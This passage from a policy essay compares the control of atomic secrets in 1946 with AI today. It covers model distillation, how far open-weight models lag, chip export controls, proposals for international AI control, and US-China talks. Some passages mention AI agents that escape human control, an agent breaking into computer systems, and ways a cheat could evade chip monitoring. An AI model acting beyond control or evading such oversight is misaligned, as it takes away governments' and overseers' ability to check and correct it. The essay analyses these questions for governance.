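OpenAI has made similar complaints. Its February letter to a congressional committee described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American companies (Defense One, 2026). On 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3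 (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*).

These accounts call for some caution because the accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Nobody has independently published the account records. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents provides better evidence that the practice is common. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried the review in November 2026, the documents describe Chinese firms and universities using American models to produce training data, mostly for smaller models. Chinese officials have defended distillation, telling their American counterparts that it is a standard technique.

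It is unknown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of it on 8 September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the official nor the company disclosures measure its overall role.

Distillation probably copies less than theft would. Even the White House memo condemning the practice said that the resulting models could match the originals on selected standard tests without matching their full performance (Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*). Kimi K3 may be an example. When the British and American institutes asked it to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, it scored 32 per cent and never gained full control of a target. The best American models averaged 76 per cent and gained full control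 in about 20 cases.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the gap. Anthropic blocks dangerous cyber requests from the public, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would have few examples of cyber attacks to copy. The institutes had switched off such blocks on the American models. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may just have put less effort into cyber attacks than into ordinary programming.

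The atomic bomb offers no close parallel to distillation. The US government could keep foreigners out of Oak Ridge, and it did not sell access to its bombs. An AI company earns its money by letting strangers use its model, though it can still make copying harder. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic claimed, on early evidence, that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. Unnamed sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences they considered looser. No public evidence confirms this, but when several companies sell similar models, the least guarded one limits what the others can protect.

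### How far behind the open models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them. The AI Security Institute warns that these releases are irreversible, because anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where no one can monitor it.

Open-weight models also show how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than it. The American centre, CAISI (2026), compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, with American models on nine benchmarks, two of which it described as held out from developers. In the British study, models were given 70 short cyber tasks as well as the longer simulated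 attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a newer estimate for cyber skills.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | Four months, or six on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, general ability | About eight months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | Four to seven months |
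| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | Six to seven months |

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance, found it eight months behind. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, which would make the real gap even larger.

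News coverage can exaggerate in the same direction. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten leading American models in a test of front-end coding, which produces the visible part of a website. Six days later, the two government institutes published their finding that Kimi K3 was far behind on cyber attacks.

It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI found that the general gap was slightly wider than its three-month average from January 2023 to October 2025. Neither result suggests that a leading company can expect to stay years ahead.

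### What perfect secrecy could buy

A hypothetical example applies the comparison of T1 and T2, a rival's delay without and with stolen information, to AI. Suppose a rival takes eight months to match a new model without stealing its weights. If it could steal them in the first week and had the chips to run them, it would need only that week. Perfect security for the weights would therefore delay the rival by a little under eight months. Stealing weights could wipe out almost all of a lead, while stealing atomic secrets probably removed about a third of the American lead at most. But the AI lead is so much shorter that keeping the weights secret would delay a rival by only months.

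This upper limit does not apply to distillation. The measured lag already reflects whatever the rivals learned from American models, so it corresponds to T2. T1, the time they would need without copying, must be at least as long, and nobody has measured it. Stopping distillation might gain the Americans a few weeks if the Chinese companies could easily have managed without it, or much more if they depend on it heavily.

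Several other things limit the comparison. The lag of open-weight models does not show how far behind a state working on its own would be. A government might have a better unreleased model, or might lack the staff and chips to match even the open ones. Access to compute differs a great deal between countries. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly for good, whereas an AI developer that keeps releasing better models can remain six months ahead indefinitely.

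A lead of months may also matter more than it sounds. AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. But in April 2026 it had observed some of its largest recorded jumps in cyber ability in two American models, and it declined to predict how soon open models would follow. If abilities rise in jumps like these, a company six months ahead may be able to do things that its rivals cannot do at all.

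### Chips and uranium

The planners of 1946 built their system around uranium because every bomb needed it and mines are hard to hide. Advanced chips look like the closest equivalent in AI. They are countable physical objects, a few companies make nearly all of the best ones, and a developer needs large numbers of them to train a leading model. Anthropic argues that even large-scale distillation requires them, so limiting chips limits both independent training and copying. The American government already restricts sales of these chips to China and announced further restrictions in November 2026.

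But physics sets the minimum amount of fissile material a bomb needs, while no such law fixes the number of chips needed for a given ability, and better methods keep reducing that number. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the two models scored almost the same. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot may have saved some effort through distillation. Still, a control system that relied on fixed limits would have to keep lowering them.

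Ord's history contains a similar surprise. American, British and Soviet wartime teams all gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium isotopes. After the war, small teams made them work with fairly minor changes, and the centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. A government watching only for plants the size of Oak Ridge could have missed a centrifuge plant.

Chips can also be reused for different purposes. Uranium in a bomb could not fuel a power station at the same time, but a company can train a medical model on its chips one month and a cyber model the next. Counting chips therefore shows more about what a developer could do than about what it is doing. A developer can also rent computing power in another country without importing any chips.

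Uranium ore turned out to be too plentiful for anyone to control for long. The best chips are more like the separation plants, because making them takes extremely specialised factories and years of know-how. This is a reason to expect control of chips to last longer. But a rival might make up for lower quality with quantity, as the Soviet Union did with poor ore, or it might get the best chips anyway. According to The Decoder, Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls.

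### Defence, danger and the value of a lead

The second premise of the scientists' argument, that no defence exists, is less certain for AI. Building the bomb first did not help the United States protect its cities from atomic attack, but in cyber security, defenders who have the best model first can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. For this reason, AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a preparation time. But a company that has several months to repair its software may not use them, and other dangers may be slower to defend against. Vaccinating people against an engineered disease, for example, would take much longer than sending a software update.

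The third premise was that an arms race would end in war. Zaidi and Dafoe think accidents with AI may be harder to prevent than nuclear accidents because AI, unlike bombs and power stations, is a complex system that adapts. If so, a race could lead to disaster without anyone deciding to attack. The threat of retaliation, which did most to weaken the scientists' argument about the bomb, would offer little protection because it cannot deter an accident. But the danger is harder to demonstrate. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as subtle, dependent on theory or seemingly fantastic, and they warn that governments may have to act before an event like Hiroshima makes these risks vivid.

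Zaidi and Dafoe also expect a lead in AI to keep its value for longer. Oppenheimer told those who wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union that extra bombs eventually add little. His argument is weaker for AI, where Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better systems stop being useful. This gives the leader more reason to keep racing and countries that fall behind more reason to worry.

Governments would also have to deal with technology they do not own. In the 1940s states paid for nearly all atomic work, and Truman could decide what happened to the plants. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep advancing AI whatever governments do. Strict controls would disrupt far more existing business, because AI is already in commercial use around the world, while almost nobody was using atomic energy when the Baruch Plan failed. Compliance would be harder to check too, because training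 a model, unlike testing a nuclear weapon, produces no explosion that other countries can detect.

Some of the contrasts they drew in 2021 are weaker now. They described AI as more public and widely shared than nuclear technology. That is still true of the field as a whole, but the leading American companies now keep the weights and many of the methods of their best models private. They also thought relations between the great powers were less zero-sum than in 1946, which is harder to believe given the quarrel over distillation.

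### Agreement or stronger security

The atomic scientists argued that, since secrecy would soon fail, the leading country should seek an agreement while it still had something to offer. This seems even more urgent with AI, because the lead is months instead of years. But the shorter lead also strengthens the objection to their argument, because a government that expects to catch up in eight months has little reason to accept terms it dislikes today. Negotiators would also have little time. The UN Atomic Energy Commission took eleven months in 1946 to get from its creation to a vote on a plan that failed. However, a country whose companies keep renewing their lead would not lose its bargaining position all at once, as the United States did in 1949.

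The opposite reading is that developers need much stronger security. Stolen weights could give a leading model to a small state or a criminal group that could never have trained one. For them, T1 might be many years, even if the strongest rival catches up quickly. Securing weights also interferes less with research than the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act did. A company can protect its weights and still let its researchers publish their ideas, although it may have commercial reasons not to.

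American officials have mostly treated distillation as a security and trade issue. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that carried it out secretly and on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitments.

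Neither better security nor sanctions would stop independent research. If an open-weight model of equal ability appears eight months later, a small state or criminal group can download it, and guarding the original will have delayed them by eight months. A longer delay would require other developers, including those in China, to keep their most dangerous models closed too, and that would take some form of agreement. The agreement would also need security, because limiting who may train a dangerous model achieves little if anyone else can steal the weights.

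## Proposals for international control of AI

Some people who want binding international rules on AI look back to 1946. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), a post by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative to decades of nuclear near misses. Other proposals borrow from the plans of that time or from the institutions that replaced them. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. Later that year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium*.

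The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods could plausibly cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades.

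| Proposal | Who would hold power | Banned or licensed | How breaches would come to light | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency (OpenAI's leaders) | An international authority | Projects above a set level of capability or compute would have to meet its standards | Inspections, audits, and tracking of compute and energy use | Limits on deployment, but no stated penalty |
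| Joint laboratory (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis) | A laboratory that member states support together | A ban on advanced AI development by anyone else | Left for others to work out | Left for others to work out |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | A council that starts with the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate the work | A ban on the largest training runs and on research towards superintelligence, and licences for medium-sized runs | Chip monitoring, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
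| Campaign post (ControlAI) | An international non-proliferation organisation | Potentially dangerous AI systems, not further defined | Measures such as third-party audits | Not specified |

### An agency, a laboratory and a campaign

The International Atomic Energy Agency is an awkward model for controlling the leaders in a technology. Its inspectors have binding rights mainly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear states open civilian sites to it voluntarily. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, two of the states that the nuclear system treats most leniently. The nuclear agency can report a breach to the Security Council, but both countries have a veto there. An AI agency with the same arrangement would soon face the problem Baruch raised in 1946, that a country could veto its own punishment.

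OpenAI's leaders would also have left companies free to own chips and train models. Lilienthal's board had rejected inspection alone because inspectors would have to work out the purpose of lawful activity. Testing might ease that problem for AI, since inspectors can examine what a finished model can do. But the companies with the best models would have the most to disclose, and the authority's limits would have no effect on a stolen copy running elsewhere. The proposal would therefore work only if developers protected their model weights, and OpenAI's leaders listed security among the things the authority should regulate.

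The joint laboratory is the proposal most like the Atomic Development Authority. Nobody else would be allowed to develop advanced AI, so any rival project would be a violation whatever its purpose. The leading companies would lose a great deal. Under the 1946 plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage, but an American AI company would have to stop its most valuable work as soon as the ban began. Its researchers might then join the laboratory and share their know-how with colleagues from rival countries.

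Hausenloy and his co-authors wanted the laboratory to be highly secure, and it would have to be. There would be fewer sets of advanced weights to guard, but a government that stole one would have a model that no other government could lawfully match on its own. Their paper expressly leaves aside whether such a ban was politically feasible and what rules would enforce it, the two questions that the planners of 1946 failed to resolve.

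ControlAI concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. It proposes starting smaller, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, with measures such as common technical standards, shared code repositories and outside audits. The comparison is limited because satellite images, which could be used to count missile silos, don't show what a data centre is training. Shared code would also help those behind catch up, so the leader would have to disclose first without knowing what it would get in return. The post calls giving up power over a technology "largely symbolic", which is hard to believe of 1946, when doing so would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreign inspectors.

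### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues argue that a pause must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Like the atomic scientists, they reason that others can develop the technology independently, so their argument would hold even if nobody stole a model's weights.

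The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The limits are set low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

Limits on the size of training runs would not be enough. The proposal cites an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer would need only 10²² operations for what takes 10²⁴ now, and would not need anyone's permission. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better ways of building general AI, but not research on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

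Lilienthal's board had decided against a ban on explosives research because it would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues reply that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do banned AI research. Governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers, and check licensed training runs for unfamiliar methods. This argument has weakened since 2025. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, AI models now contribute to the research that produces their successors. A government could therefore do more secret research with fewer people who might reveal it.

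On enforcement, the treaty is closer to the board's plan than to Baruch's. The council would begin with two members, and it is hard to see how it could act against either. If China or the United States broke the treaty, the other would have to respond on its own. In 1946, Acheson and Lippmann had expected violations to be handled this way whatever the veto rules were.

The paper admits that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead". American companies could keep running their existing models but could not train better ones. To make this easier to accept, the paper suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Small mutual steps might avoid the dispute over stages that divided Baruch and Gromyko. However, the paper also warns that delay lets chips spread and makes them harder to track, so a gradual approach might win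 consent but could leave fewer chips that the treaty can control.

### What chip monitoring would reveal

The treaty's verification relies on the large number of chips that training takes, and has four steps:

1. Governments would find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, intelligence and inspections at short notice.
2. They would track every new chip from the factory.
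3. They would bring large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

An unregistered cluster would break the treaty whatever its use, as a national uranium mine would have under the board's plan. Scher and colleagues insist on finding the existing chips because each government would otherwise assume the other was hiding some.

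The system should give a fairly good picture of where the large clusters are, but a poorer one of what they are doing, because much of today's training involves having a model produce answers and reinforcing the good ones, which looks partly like ordinary use. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips, though the hope is that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually replace some inspections. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the development of leading models.

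Monitoring would reduce but not remove the conflict between transparency and security that Baruch's inspectors would have faced. Inspectors at a registered data centre would not need to travel around the country, but a search for hidden chips would still take them to places a government wanted to keep private. Verification might also leak sensitive information, and inspectors working beside the chips could be well placed to steal a model's weights.

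Small clusters would escape oversight. If an H100 chip performs a million billion useful operations a second, about half its peak speed at low precision, sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A determined cheat could therefore evade the licensing rule quite easily, but evading the ban would take much longer. Ten such groups of chips working together could reach 10²⁴ in about ten weeks if the slow connections between them caused no delay, but in practice the delay would be considerable.

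### Stolen and openly released weights

Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Anyone who had stolen or downloaded such a model could run it on too few chips to require registration. Monitoring would still limit the scale of its use, since a government that wanted to run thousands of copies would need a large cluster, where inspectors might notice them.

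Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty mainly prevents training. They want countries to adopt it before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because once such a system exists, governments would also need more intrusive measures to control how models are used. The treaty therefore protects less each time a developer trains a more dangerous model, and even less if someone publishes the weights.

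A freeze on training would also make stealing model weights more rewarding. If nobody could lawfully train a better model, a stolen one might remain among the best in the world for as long as the treaty lasted, instead of falling behind within months. The treaty's success would therefore depend on protecting existing weights, even though the case for it does not rely on weights being hard to protect.

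### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country close to gaining sole control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and escalate to bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to gain such control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it largely exists already.

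Under this approach, intelligence agencies would look for dangerous AI projects, and each government would decide when to act. There would be no licensing, and no international body would hold power. The approach also includes controls on chips and better security for model weights, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

The strategy is closer to preventive attack than to the mutual assured destruction its name recalls. Brodie's commander was to retaliate after bombs had fallen, whereas a government following this strategy must act before its rival has anything to use, as Israel did against Iraq's reactor in 1981. It must therefore judge how close the rival is. The CIA had good evidence of Soviet uranium production and still misjudged the date of the first bomb by nearly four years. The largest data centres may be easy to see, but without inspectors it would be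 even harder to tell what the chips inside were doing.

Deterrence avoids the worst diplomatic problem of 1946, because nobody has to disclose or surrender anything first. But it depends on leading projects remaining vulnerable. A developer that kept out foreign spies and hackers would protect its weights, but its rivals would be less able to monitor or stop its work. Sabotage would also come too late once copies of the weights had spread.

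The treaty and the deterrence strategy overlap, since Scher and colleagues would also disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort. The main difference is that under the treaty, governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and would have inspectors to help establish the facts. That should make a mistaken attack less likely. Deterrence between governments also does little about a project that they all tolerate and later cannot control. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

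### Whether binding control is infeasible, dangerous or unnecessary

The most obvious obstacle is that the American president does not want binding control. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and calling the technology "almost completely good". Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect political will to appear once leaders understand the risk. The experience of 1946 is a reason not to rely on this, because American and Soviet leaders had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and still did not agree.

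Others fear that control would be dangerous even if it were possible. A treaty that requires tracking chips and watching researchers, and gives the most powerful governments authority over everyone's computing, could help a dictator. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it might leave very few people, perhaps one to ten, in control of a superintelligence. They would keep the new powers narrow and put them under the control of several countries. This reply should satisfy people who expect superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see the surveillance as a real harm and the benefit as speculative.

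A common objection is that the United States cannot slow down while China continues. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but argues that people who fear a Chinese lead have not shown how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the objection. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Following closely includes distillation and theft, but also reading published research and copying proven methods. The longer figure is therefore a rough estimate of how long rediscovery would take with very little help, and nobody has measured it directly.

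If the estimate is about right, slowing the leader would also slow its followers. If American companies held each new model back for six extra months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. The bomb offers little precedent for this, since Soviet physicists did not need a steady supply of new American designs. But the argument supports a modest slowdown much better than a halt. Chinese developers who can make progress by themselves would eventually pass a leader that had stopped, which is why Scher and colleagues want China in the treaty from the start.

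### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. China welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

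In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country might be one of them.

On 10 or 11 November, Bessent said that the United States had established the dialogue and expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should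 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying, more generally, that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. By early December neither government seemed to have published results from a formal session of the dialogue.

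Nothing agreed so far would restrict training, chips or weights. The talks resemble the confidential first conversation that Bohr wanted in 1944 more than the system Baruch proposed. Meanwhile, the United States is trying to keep its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced new chip restrictions that also cover chips Chinese companies rent in other countries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Soviet leaders had a similar reason to wait in 1946, when they too believed they could catch up.

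### What the companies have offered

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, it recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. He points out that no public authority would receive the reports or punish a company that broke its commitments. The signatories called the accord "morally binding", but the company heads would give up very little under it, and only their own boards would enforce it.

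In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He added that Anthropic, which wanted to slow the race, was winning it.

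In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for American laws to make companies comply. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists his five principles:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it.
- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
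- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with about as much access as an employee.
- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would keep a new model from developing its own successor without human involvement.
- Regulators could block training or deployment above certain levels of capability if the safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model on its own by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continued. It said it would wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on improving later ones. To make theft harder, it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

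Anthropic stopped first and set no conditions, whereas the American government in 1946 never offered to stop making bombs while it negotiated. But six weeks is only about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead, and no competitor has to follow. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best standards badly inadequate. A law like the one Amodei proposes would bind his American competitors but not developers in China.

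Altman and Brockman, who had proposed the inspection agency in 2023, published a statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggested using perplexity, among other tests, to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores indicating better predictions.

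Perplexity would be a useful common measure in any international agreement, because governments need a way to compare models in order to limit them. It would also reflect a model's capabilities more closely than a count of chips. But only someone with access to a model can measure its perplexity, so a foreign government would have to trust the company's figure or send inspectors.
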